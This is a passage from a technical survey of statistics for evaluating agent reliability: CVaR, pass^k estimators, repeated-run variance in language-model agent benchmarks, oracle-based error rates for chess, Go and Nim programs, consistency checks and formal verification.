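The 1% quantile is 1 for the first and third robots, since both earn 1 in far more than 99% of deliveries. It is 0.9995 for the second robot, which therefore ranks last by this measure even though it is the only one that never fails. The first robot's quantile drops to 0 only when β is 0.05% or less. Quantiles also do not measure how bad the episodes below them are. If the penalty for the third robot's accidents were a million instead of 99, its 1% quantile would still be 1.

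### The worst of n episodes

An evaluator can also report the lowest return in a test of n rollouts. Its expected value is

$$W_n = \mathbb{E}\left[\min(R_1, \dots, R_n)\right]$$

The first robot's expected worst reward over n deliveries is the probability that all n succeed, calculated earlier as 0.95 for 100 deliveries and 0.61 for 1,000. The third robot's expected worst reward over 100 deliveries is also 0.95, because its failures are 100 times as rare but each loses 100 times as much reward.

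The worst return in a test does reflect how severe a failure is, but it also depends on the length of the test, so a robot tested for longer will tend to look worse. It is also very noisy because it depends on a single episode. In a test of 100 deliveries, the third robot's worst return is usually 1, but in about one test in 2,000 it is −99. A recording of the worst episode is probably more useful to study than its return is as a score.

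### Subtracting the spread

Flageat, Lim and Cully (2024), in *Beyond Expected Return*, start from a robot that cooks breakfast. One policy makes a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs on the other 15% of mornings, while another makes a decent breakfast every day, and both have the same expected return. To let the user express a preference between them, they recommend the *lower confidence bound* of the return:

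$$\mathrm{LCB}(\pi) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\sigma(\pi)$$

Here σ (sigma) measures how much the policy's returns vary between episodes, and λ (lambda) is a weight the user chooses. With λ = 0, the bound is the mean. Despite its name, the bound is not a confidence limit on the estimated mean. Running more rollouts narrows a confidence interval without reducing the variation in returns.

If σ is the standard deviation and λ is 1, the three delivery robots score 0.977, 0.9995 and 0.776, which ranks them sensibly. But Flageat and colleagues mainly use the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the returns from their own median, because a few unusual rollouts cannot distort it. It is zero for all three robots, since more than half of each robot's deliveries earn exactly its median return. The lower confidence bound then equals the mean for any λ.

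The paper's own breakfast example has the same problem. Suppose a superb breakfast always scores 1 and a burnt one always scores 0. For the policy that burns eggs, 85% of breakfasts score 1, so the median is 1, the median absolute deviation is zero, and the bound cannot distinguish the two policies. The standard deviation, which the paper reports in an appendix, would be 0.36 for that policy. However, it penalises unusually good results as much as unusually bad ones. At high values of λ, a robot that usually earns 0.5 and occasionally earns 1 would get a better score if it always earned 0.5.

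The median absolute deviation does work when a policy's returns vary constantly. Flageat and colleagues added various kinds of noise to two simulated robots and ran each trained policy 256 times, with ten training seeds per algorithm. On Ant, a four-legged robot, with noise in its actions, the deviation was about 0.9 for evolution strategies, which improve a policy by trying random changes to its parameters. It was 108 and 119 for two standard algorithms, TD3 and SAC. Being steadier seemed to lower the policies' average returns. On HalfCheetah, however, ordinary evolution strategies gave less steady policies than TD3 under four of the five kinds of noise.

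### Conditional value at risk

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the mean return of the worst share β of episodes. One can write it as the average of all the quantiles up to β:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(R) = \frac{1}{\beta}\int_0^\beta Q_u(R)\,du$$

To estimate CVaR, an evaluator sorts the returns of n rollouts and averages the lowest βn of them. When β = 1, this is the ordinary mean, and as β shrinks towards zero, it approaches the worst return the policy can get. CVaR therefore reflects both how often an agent fails and how badly, without penalising it for unusually high returns.

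The choice of β matters a great deal. In 100,000 deliveries, the first robot falls about 50 times. The worst 1% of its deliveries are 1,000 episodes, of which 50 are failures and 950 are complete successes, so their average is still 0.95. More generally, if an agent earns 1 except in a share p of episodes, where it earns 1 − c, then for any β of at least p

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta = 1 - \frac{pc}{\beta}$$

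If the share of worst deliveries being averaged is much larger than the failure rate, successes dilute the failures. The first robot averages 0 only when the share is 0.05% or less. At a share of 0.05%, the third robot also averages 0, because 1% of those deliveries earn −99 and the rest earn 1. Its average falls to −99 only when the share is 0.0005% or less.

| Statistic | Falls once in 2,000 | Always slightly late | Injures someone once in 200,000 |
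|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.9995 | 0.9995 | 0.9995 |
| Failure rate (return of 0 or less) | 0.05% | 0 | 0.0005% |
| 1% quantile | 1 | 0.9995 | 1 |
| Expected worst of 100 episodes | 0.951 | 0.9995 | 0.950 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 0.977 | 0.9995 | 0.776 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 0.95 | 0.9995 | 0.95 |
| CVaR, worst 0.05% | 0 | 0.9995 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 0.0005% | 0 | 0.9995 | −99 |

An evaluator has to choose β before knowing how rare the failures are, and small shares require many rollouts. The worst 0.05% is five episodes out of 10,000 rollouts, but only half an episode out of 1,000. Reporting CVaR at several shares is better than relying on one, provided the smallest share still contains a reasonable number of episodes.

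None of the statistics in the table can reflect a failure that does not occur in the rollouts. If the first robot never meets a broken lift during the test, its estimated failure rate is 0 and every other estimate in its column is 1.

### Success on every attempt

Evaluators of language-model agents usually have a fixed set of tasks and let the agent attempt each one several times. Suppose the agent solves task i with probability $\rho_i$ (rho), the attempts are independent, and there are M tasks. Two statistics then summarise what happens over k attempts:

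$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[1-(1-\rho_i)^k\right], \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\rho_i^k$$

The first, *pass@k*, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits programming problems, where automatic tests can pick out the attempt that worked. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a simulation of customer service, introduced *pass^k*, the probability that all k attempts succeed. This suits customer service because an agent's success with one customer doesn't help another who got the wrong refund. When k = 1, both equal the average success rate.

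Two agents with the same average can have very different values of pass^k:

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every task 90% of the time | 0.90 | almost 1 | 0.43 |
| Always solves 90% of tasks and never the rest | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

These two agents are the extremes, since any agent with an average success rate of 90% has a pass^8 between 0.43 and 0.90. The first agent is the better choice if someone can check each answer and ask for another attempt. If users can learn which tasks not to give the agent, the second is better.

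A high pass^k can therefore coexist with tasks on which the agent fails every time. If the evaluator treats deliveries with and without a working lift as separate tasks and weights them by how often they occur, the robot that always takes the stairs when the lift is broken has a pass^k of 0.9995 for every k. For the robot that drops its parcel at random in one delivery out of 2,000, pass^k falls steadily as k grows and reaches one half at k = 1,386. But pass^k depends on which conditions stay fixed between attempts, so the two robots have identical scores if the evaluator instead treats all deliveries as one task and leaves the lift to chance.

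For tasks with graded scores, *Claw-Eval* (2026) counts a task as passed on every trial if the lowest of its k scores reaches a threshold. This is the worst of n episodes again, with a threshold added. With three trials per task, moving the threshold from 0.75 to anywhere between 0.70 and 0.80 left the ranking of agents much the same, with a rank correlation of at least 0.89, but moving it to 0.90 lowered the correlation to 0.74.

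### Eight successes out of ten

Nobody knows the true $\rho_i$, so evaluators have to estimate pass^k. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k for that task as

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

This is the share of all possible groups of k attempts, chosen from the n, that contain only successes. With 8 successes in 10 attempts and k = 8, only one of the 45 possible groups contains no failures, so the estimate is 1/45, or 2.2%. Raising the observed success rate to the power k instead gives 0.8⁸, or 16.8%.

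*AgentWorld* (2026) uses the same example to warn against trusting an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, and interprets 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row will be satisfied. But if the agent really succeeds 80% of the time, that chance is 16.8%. The lower figure reflects chance in this particular sample. One more success would have raised the estimate to 20%, and two more to 100%.

| Successes in 10 attempts | Combinatorial estimate of pass^8 | Success rate to the power 8 | Chance of this result if the true rate is 80% |
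|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 11% |
| 9 | 20% | 43% | 27% |
| 8 | 2.2% | 16.8% | 30% |
| 7 or fewer | 0 | 5.8% or less | 32% |

The combinatorial estimator is nevertheless correct on average. Weighting its values by the chances in the last column gives the true value, 16.8%. The simpler method averages 28.7% for the same agent, because chance successes raise the eighth power by more than chance failures lower it. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain this bias and derive the exact variance of both estimators in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. For ten attempts at a true success rate of 80%, the standard deviation is about 30 percentage points for the combinatorial estimator and 29 for the simpler one.

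Ten attempts at one task are too few to estimate pass^8. By the Clopper-Pearson interval, 8 successes in 10 are compatible with true success rates from 44% to 97%, and so with pass^8 values from about 0.2% to 82%. Averaging over many tasks partly cancels these errors, so pass^k is much more reliable for a whole benchmark than for a single task. An unbiased estimator matters more for the benchmark average, because averaging reduces noise but does not remove a consistent bias.

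### Repeated attempts by language-model agents

Most recent evidence on these measures comes from language-model agents. Many of these agents score far below the maximum reward on their benchmarks, so their results illustrate how the measures behave but are not evidence about the few remaining failures of a near-maximal policy.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 software faults that an agent must repair. Each model ran with two scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools) and at two temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and at zero the model should always choose the most probable one. Ten complete runs of each of the 12 combinations gave 60,000 attempts.

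Across ten runs of the same agent with the same settings, the highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation, because rounding and parallel computation can still change which token has the highest probability. Two runs at zero temperature began with the same 93 tokens, but within the next few words one chose to search a single file and the other a whole directory. Only the second repaired the fault. Many papers report improvements of two or three points from a single run. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a real improvement of two points typically takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting one point takes about 36.

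Each score is an average over 500 tasks, so these differences between runs understate how inconsistent an agent is on individual tasks. Repeated attempts at each task show more of that inconsistency. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or processing an insurance claim, 20 times each. A program checked the resulting database, so an agent failed if it updated the wrong record, even if it sent a polite message.

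| Agent | Benchmark | k | Average success | At least one success in k | Success in all k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | Software faults | 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 | Software faults | 5 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Office tasks | 20 | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | Office tasks | 20 | 57.4% | – | 17.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Office tasks | 20 | 66.5% | – | 47.5% |

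Claude Opus 5 leads Kimi-K3 by 9 points on average success and by 30 points on success in all 20 attempts, so the average understates their difference for unsupervised work. The average also hides variation between tasks. Devstral-2 solves many tasks dependably and fails others most of the time. Its average success rate is 63.5%, and it succeeded on all five attempts 49% of the time. If it had solved each task with the same 63.5% probability, it would have succeeded on all five only 10% of the time.

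Training can make an agent more consistent without extending the range of tasks it can solve. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B on the office tasks before and after further reinforcement learning. Average success rose in all five business areas, and pass^5 and pass^20 also rose, but the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in 5 or 20 attempts did not clearly change. On 104 banking-support tasks, average success rose from 48% to 62%, even though the observed success rate fell on 28 of them. Some of those declines are probably due to chance.

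When an agent makes the same mistake every time, breaking its average score down by condition is more informative than repeating the attempts. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 97 industrial data-analysis tasks in which an intermediate check determines whether the next analysis is valid. For instance, an unreliable measuring gauge makes the later calculations worthless. At decision points that appeared in both a passing and a failing version, the models chose correctly 92% of the time when the check passed and 19% when it failed. Even with three attempts at each task, models succeeded at least once on only 23–37% of tasks, depending on the model, and all three times on 10–29%.

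Continuing was the right choice at 248 of the 300 decisions in the benchmark, so an agent that never stopped could still be right 83% of the time. Such an agent resembles the robot that handles every delivery except those with a broken lift. The 19% figure comes from a strict rule under which an agent failed if it ran the invalid analysis at all, even if it left the result out of its report. Experts who read a sample of the reports estimated that the agents acted on invalid evidence in 47% of the cases where the check had failed.

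### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, wanted measures that do not simply rise with the average success rate. Drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, they defined twelve metrics in four groups:

| Group | What the metrics compare |
|---|---|
| Consistency (4) | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, and cost across repeated runs |
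| Robustness (3) | Success with and without tool failures, changed data formats, and reworded instructions |
| Predictability (3) | The agent's stated confidence and its actual success |
| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The metric for consistent outcomes shows how such a measure works. If the agent solves task i in a share $\hat{\rho}_i$ of its runs, and there are M tasks, the metric equals

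$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[1 - 4\hat{\rho}_i(1-\hat{\rho}_i)\right]$$

A task contributes 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time. With enough runs, an agent that solves every task 90% of the time scores 0.64, while an agent that always solves the same 90% of tasks scores 1. An agent that never solves any task also scores 1, so this metric is useful only alongside accuracy.

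Rabanser and colleagues evaluated 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, after excluding 24 airline tasks that other researchers had found to contain errors. Each model attempted each task five times under identical conditions. Further runs used reworded instructions, altered data formats, or tools that failed with 20% probability.

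Over those 24 months, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Models became better at matching their stated confidence to their success rate, but many still failed when someone reworded the instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

This is good evidence that higher accuracy does not automatically bring consistency, but the comparison between the two rates of progress needs care. Most models already scored near the maximum for coping with tool failures and changed formats, so those metrics had little room to rise. Outcome consistency can also fall when an agent improves. For example, it drops from 1 to 0 on a task that the agent used to fail every time and now solves half the time. The study also used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each.

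The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and leaves out safety. The reason is the one that runs through this section: an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would look fine in an average. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, as

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{Saf}} = 1 - \Pr(\text{violation}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

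with severities of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high. Keeping safety out of the overall average is sensible, but this score is itself an average. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a low-severity violation in 4%. Only the separate metrics for frequency and severity distinguish them.

### Changing the required success rate

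One can also fix the success rate and estimate how hard a task the agent can complete at that rate. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% or 80% *time horizon* is the estimated length of task at which it succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

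Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% thus shortens the horizon by a factor of at least five. The exact factor is unknown because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. An 80% horizon also doesn't show whether the model always fails the same fifth of the tasks or occasionally fails each of them. And 80% is far below the delivery robot's 99.95%. To estimate a horizon at that level, METR would need thousands of attempts at tasks short enough for the model to almost always succeed.

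## Checking play against known right answers

The statistics in the last section are computed from episode results, so they can only reflect failures that happen during the test. In some games an evaluator can instead check each decision with an *oracle*, a solver or table that gives the correct value of every action in a state. The evaluator shows the agent a position, notes its move, and uses the oracle to find the move's gap, which is how much less the move is worth than the best one. The agent does not have to reach the position in play, so a rare position is as easy to test as a common one.

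This method counts an agent's mistakes even in games it wins, which would look like successes if you checked only the results. Kong and colleagues used a solver to check games in which an AlphaZero-style program played Connect Four against itself. In 814 positions, the player to move was losing against best play. In 117 of them (14%), that player still won because its opponent later made a mistake.

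Grading moves also removes the effect of luck, because a perfect backgammon player's gaps add up to zero even in games it loses. If the oracle assumes the same opponent that the agent faces, the average sum of gaps per game equals the shortfall, so an evaluator can measure the shortfall from the moves.

### Where the right answers come from

For chess endings, the oracle is a *tablebase*. It lists every position with a given set of pieces, the result with perfect play, the moves that achieve it, and often the number of moves to checkmate. Chess suits this method because captured pieces never return. An ending can lead only to endings with the same number of pieces or fewer, so each table can build on smaller ones. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, a talk by Haque, Husna and colleagues, contrasts this with Go, which does not become simpler as the game goes on. Nobody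 can build such tables for Go, and only special endings have exact solutions.

Connect Four is small enough for a solver to search to the end of the game. Chomp has a more mathematical oracle. Two players take turns choosing a square from what is left of a rectangular board, and each move removes that square together with all the squares below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the top-left corner loses. Every position s has a *Grundy number*:

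$$g(s) = \operatorname{mex}\{\,g(s') : s' \text{ is reachable from } s \text{ in one move}\,\}$$

Here mex means the smallest non-negative whole number missing from the set. The player to move is losing exactly when g(s) = 0, so from any other position the right move leaves the opponent a position with Grundy number 0.

On a 2×2 board, a player left with only the corner has lost, so that position has Grundy number 0. A pair of squares in a row or column allows one safe move, which leaves the corner, so its number is mex{0} = 1. An L of three squares can only become a pair, so its number is mex{1} = 0. The full board can become an L or a pair, so its number is mex{0, 1} = 2. The winning first move is to take the square diagonally opposite the corner, which leaves the L, whose number is 0.

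### Leela in simple chess endings

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero. In nine kinds of ending with three or four pieces, counting the kings, they tested every legal position in which a move could turn a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Only such moves counted as mistakes, so taking longer to win did not count against Leela.

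They ran Leela's strongest network of May 2021 with and without search. Without search, it played the move its policy network ranked highest. With search, it first ran 400 simulations, each extending its analysis of possible continuations.

| Ending (each side also has a king) | Positions | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen, rook or pawn against nothing | 54,031 | 5 | 0 |
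| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 |
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 |

Leela made a mistake in about one in 430 of all the four-piece positions without search and one in 29,000 with it. (These rates come from the counts in the table, which do not match some of the percentages that the paper gives separately for wins and draws.) An early version of the network, after only 60 training updates, made mistakes in 10% of the same positions without search and 0.8% with it.

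These results are old, and a current program would probably do better. But Leela was already far stronger than any human, and it still misplayed some won and drawn positions with only four pieces. A random sample of 1,000 positions from this set would have included none of its mistakes about 97% of the time.

Haque and colleagues measured the difficulty of a winning position by the number of moves to checkmate. In the endings they examined this way, the network without search made more mistakes when few positions had the same number of moves to checkmate. This is what we would expect if training leaves rare mistakes in place, but the evidence is indirect because they did not count how often such positions came up in training. Search corrected all the mistakes in the shorter wins but left some in the longer ones.

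More search did not always help at first. In one position, Leela's network alone chose a winning pawn move, but with searches of up to 1,600 simulations, Leela chose a king move that only drew. With 2,700 simulations, it returned to the winning move. In another position, both the network alone and a small search chose a drawing move, and Leela needed about 12,000 simulations to find a win.

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, by Sadmine, Husna and Müller, later compared the two programs on 17 kinds of endgame with up to five pieces. The researchers set both programs to the same playing strength, below Leela's best, and tested them mostly without search. Leela made mistakes in 1.32% of winning positions and 1.07% of drawn ones, while Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% and 1.67%, respectively.

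Some of these mistakes look strange to a chess player. White usually wins easily with a queen and rook against a single pawn. Stockfish made a mistake in only 0.26% of the winning positions, but White was already attacking the pawn in 87% of those, compared with 58% of the positions it played correctly. So a position that looks easy to people isn't necessarily one the program will play correctly. When Sadmine and colleagues added a small search in four endings, both programs made far fewer mistakes.

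### KataGo in Go endings

Late in a game of Go, the board may split into several small battles, separated by stones that neither side can capture. A solver can analyse each battle on its own and then work out the best order to play them in. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) used such a solver to test KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program.

The first test set was 22 published problems in which White is to move and can win by half a point. With a search of 100 positions, KataGo found a winning move in 74% of them on average. The solver also played out nine of the problems perfectly, which gave 126 further positions, many of them easier. KataGo was right in 98% of those. On a third set of 371 positions, it was right 99.7% of the time. Its accuracy therefore depended heavily on who had chosen the positions and how.

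Husna and Müller then had KataGo play whole endings against the solver, starting from positions in the perfectly played games. KataGo won 90.8% of them. With a margin of half a point, a single mistake loses the game, because the solver never makes a mistake that would let KataGo recover. Even a small mistake rate per move therefore leads to a noticeable rate of lost games.

Larger searches did not reliably fix the mistakes. As the search grew from 100 to 102,400 positions, the strong network's success rate first rose and then fell. In one problem, KataGo never found the only winning move, even after searching more than 200,000 positions, and it estimated its chance of winning at below 40% even though perfect play guaranteed a win.

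Mathematicians composed the original problems to be hard, and few real games depend on such fine distinctions. The study is good evidence that KataGo is not perfect in these endings, but it does not show how often KataGo makes mistakes in ordinary games. KataGo also loses to opponents trained to exploit it, which is a separate kind of evidence that its play is imperfect.

Programs with strong reputations can also make mistakes much more often. Husna and Müller report that two leading programs for awari (also known as Oware), Marvin and Softwari, had seemed almost perfect until Romein and Bal solved the game. Checked against the solution, they chose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

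### Connect Four and Chomp

Kong and colleagues compared two kinds of agent. One learned by ordinary AlphaZero self-play. The other also trained on the oracle's answers, through an extra term that rewarded its network for giving high probability to correct moves. In the table below, "own games" are 60 games in which each agent played itself, and "random positions" are positions reached by playing random legal moves.

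| Agent | Correct moves in own games | Flawless games | Correct in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four, ordinary | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 33 of 56 |
| Connect Four, oracle-aided | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 43 of 56 |
| Chomp 9×10, ordinary | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp 9×10, oracle-aided | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp 10×11, ordinary | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 14 of 35 |
| Chomp 10×11, oracle-aided | 100% | 60 of 60 | 29 of 35 |

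The Connect Four test was stricter than its figures suggest. Kong and colleagues accepted only the solver's highest-scoring moves, so a move that wins more slowly or loses sooner than necessary counts as a mistake.

The paper prints one of the ordinary agent's games in full. The solver marked 8 of the 39 moves as errors. Three of them changed only the speed of a win or loss. The other five changed the result with best play, including the first move, which turned a win for the first player into a loss. Counting only those five as errors would raise the agent's accuracy in this game from 79% to 87%.

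Kong and colleagues present the ordinary agents as strong but imperfect players, though the evidence for their strength is thin. The paper gives no rating, win rate or result against an outside opponent. The Connect Four agents trained on 14,000 games and the Chomp agents on 7,000, which is very little for this method. In Connect Four, the first mistake came within the first two moves on average, and on both rectangular Chomp boards the ordinary agent's first move was wrong in all 60 games. The 60 games for each agent came from only three trained networks, so the agents presumably chose some moves at random, which would add mistakes.

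The study therefore provides little evidence about agents with near-maximal reward, apart from the oracle-aided agent on the 10×11 board. That agent moved first, made all 793 of its moves correctly, and won every game. But it chose a wrong move in 6 of the 35 random positions. Its own games never tested it in those positions, because its correct play limited which positions could arise and its only opponent was a copy of itself. With a sample of 35, its true mistake rate on random positions could be anywhere from about 7% to 34%, but even one mistake shows that the agent is not perfect on all legal positions.

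On the 9×10 board the pattern appears to reverse, with mistakes in the agent's own games and none in the random positions. This may be chance, since an agent that is right 94.8% of the time would get all 34 random positions right in about one test in six.

In the two square-board games that Kong and colleagues print, on 9×9 and 10×10 boards, the ordinary agent followed the winning strategy exactly. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the corner, which leaves a row and a column of equal length, and then copies each of the opponent's moves in the other line. Adding one column to the board removes the symmetry this strategy needs, and the agent did not find another way to win.

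### Nim

In Nim, the oracle is a short calculation. Write the heap sizes in binary, one under another, and mark each column 1 if it contains an odd number of 1s and 0 if it contains an even number. If every column is 0, the player to move is losing. Otherwise, the winning moves are those that make every column 0.

Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style agents on boards with five, six and seven heaps. The five-heap game starts with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the only winning move is to take the whole heap of nine. The trained network gave this move a probability of 97.9%.

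If the first player mistakenly takes two counters from the heap of seven, the heaps become 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9. The second player can then win only by taking seven counters from the heap of nine. The network gave a probability of 97.4% to taking eight, which loses. Search did not correct this error, even after more than four million simulations. The agent played the opening correctly but failed to exploit a mistake on the opponent's first turn.

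The gap between winning and playing correctly was even wider with seven heaps. Zhou and Riis rated each version of the agent by its games against earlier versions, and the rating rose for about 420 rounds of training before levelling off. Yet the move the network ranked highest was correct hardly more often than a random move, and its predictions of who would win were right about half the time. The rating rose because the agent was beating its earlier versions, which were also poor at Nim.

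The researchers ran two further experiments to find the cause. When they replaced the five-heap agent's neural networks with tables with a separate entry for each position, its moves were correct about twice as often. They also changed the rules so that each player owned certain heaps and could win by taking one counter at a time. In that version, the neural network found the best strategy within ten rounds. Self-play could therefore produce good moves, but the networks struggled to learn a rule that depends on whether totals are odd or even. Under such a rule, changing a single counter can reverse the right answer.

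Nim is an extreme case, since most games do not depend so heavily on odd and even totals. Zhou and Riis also acknowledge that they did not try every architecture or setting, and other networks might do better.

### All positions or the positions the agent reaches

Mistake rates from these studies are easy to misread because each is an average over a particular set of positions. Let ε(s) be the probability that the policy makes a mistake in state s. If S is the set of all the positions on the oracle's list, an evaluator can calculate either of these:

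$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\varepsilon(s) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_{s} d^{\pi}(s)\,\varepsilon(s)$$

The left expression weights every position equally. The right one weights each position by how often the policy reaches it, so it gives the share of the agent's actual decisions that are mistakes.

An agent's error rate on a list of positions can be higher or lower than its error rate in actual play. Suppose an evaluator lists 1,000 situations in which the delivery robot from earlier must choose between the lift, the ramp and the stairs, and the lift is out of order in half of them. The robot makes a mistake in 50% of the listed situations but in only one delivery out of 2,000. In Connect Four, the empty board is one position among trillions, but every game begins there. An agent that played correctly in every other position would score almost perfectly on the full list and still make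 a mistake whenever it moved first.

Leela made 46 mistakes with a queen against a rook, or one per 34,000 positions on the list. The rate in real games could be higher or lower, because earlier play by two competent sides might lead to those 46 positions much more often than one time in 34,000, or never. Haque and colleagues also left out positions where every move had the same result. Including them would have lowered the rate without changing the program.

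An evaluator who wants to predict how often an agent will go wrong in normal use should grade the decisions it makes in its own episodes, against the opponents it will meet. An error rate over all positions is more useful to someone who wants to analyse arbitrary positions with the program, or who does not know how conditions will change. Neither rate limits the damage a deliberate opponent could do, since an opponent who knew one of the 46 positions could try to steer the game there. A list of the mistakes is more useful than any average for assessing that risk, and only a check of every position can produce a complete list.

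Kong and colleagues generated positions by playing random legal moves, which produces positions in different proportions from either good play or a uniform draw from the list. Such a sample is an easy way to look for mistakes away from the agent's usual games, but the resulting percentage has no obvious meaning outside the experiment.

### Checking whether evaluations agree with each other

Oracles exist only for tasks that someone has already solved. For other tasks, an evaluator may still know how the right answers to two questions must be related. For example, perfect play from the same chess position always gives the same result. If a program plays itself from that position and White wins some games while Black wins others, the program must have made mistakes, even if the evaluator does not know what the right result is.

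Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a systematic test. A *consistency rule* says that if some inputs have a certain relation P, then the correct outputs must have a relation Q. The evaluator looks for inputs where

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)\ \text{holds but}\ Q(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n))\ \text{does not,}$$

where f is the program being tested. At least one of its outputs is then wrong.

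Fluri and colleagues applied four such rules to Leela, which rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Turning or mirroring a board without pawns should not change the rating, nor should swapping the two colours. If a player has only one legal move, the rating should be the same before and after it. The rating should also stay nearly the same after the move Leela recommends. Most of the positions came from master games, but for the first rule the researchers generated random positions without pawns. Leela searched 400 positions for each rating.

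| What changes | Pairs or groups tested | Ratings differ by over 0.05 | By over 0.25 | By over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board turned or mirrored | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move played | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move played | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Colours swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

If two ratings of equivalent positions differ by 0.5, at least one of them is wrong by 0.25 or more, but comparing them does not show which one. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it rated Black's chance at 0%, because the move allowed White to force checkmate.

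Large contradictions were rare, and eight times as much search made them only three to seven times rarer. Eliminating them by searching more would therefore take an enormous amount of computation.

Contradictory ratings also do not always mean a mistake in play, because Leela might rate a board wrongly and still choose the best move on it. Passing every check proves little, since a program that rated all positions as 0 would satisfy all four rules and be useless. Consistency checks can therefore find errors where no oracle exists, but they cannot estimate how many errors there are.

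Consistency checks are most valuable outside games, where few tasks have been solved. Fluri and colleagues also used them to test language models' forecasts, for which nobody knows the right answers in advance. For instance, if a model predicts the world record for a race in several future years, the predicted time should never get slower. GPT-4 and an older model often broke such rules.

### Proving that a policy never fails

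An evaluator who knows exactly how the environment works may be able to prove that a property holds in every possible episode, which is called *formal verification*. Proofs about large neural networks are difficult, so Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama first trained a simpler policy to imitate the network. Their method, VIPER (*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, 2018), produces a *decision tree*, which selects an action through a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the state.

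In a toy version of Pong, the agent moves a paddle left or right to keep a ball in the arena. The original network had 600 neurons. The tree had 31 nodes and earned a perfect reward.

To prove that the tree would never lose, they chose a set of safe states and tried to show that a ball starting in one of them would return to the set after a fixed number of steps. If so, the ball will keep returning to safe states forever, because the same argument applies from each new state. Both the movement of the ball and the tree's decisions follow simple linear rules within separate regions, so the claim can be written as a set of equations and inequalities. A program called Z3 then either finds a starting state that violates the claim or proves that none exists.

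Z3 found a counterexample in less than five seconds. When the ball started at a certain place on the right, the tree policy failed despite its perfect score. Bastani and colleagues then made the paddle slightly longer, and the proof succeeded. This changed the game rather than the policy, so the proof does not show that the policy was perfect in the original game.

A proof also covers only the property that someone chose to prove. In the same study, VIPER produced a tree for balancing a pole on a moving cart. The tree earned the maximum reward of 200, but neither it nor the network it imitated was stable. The reward only required the pole to stay above a certain height, so by that standard neither agent was making a mistake.

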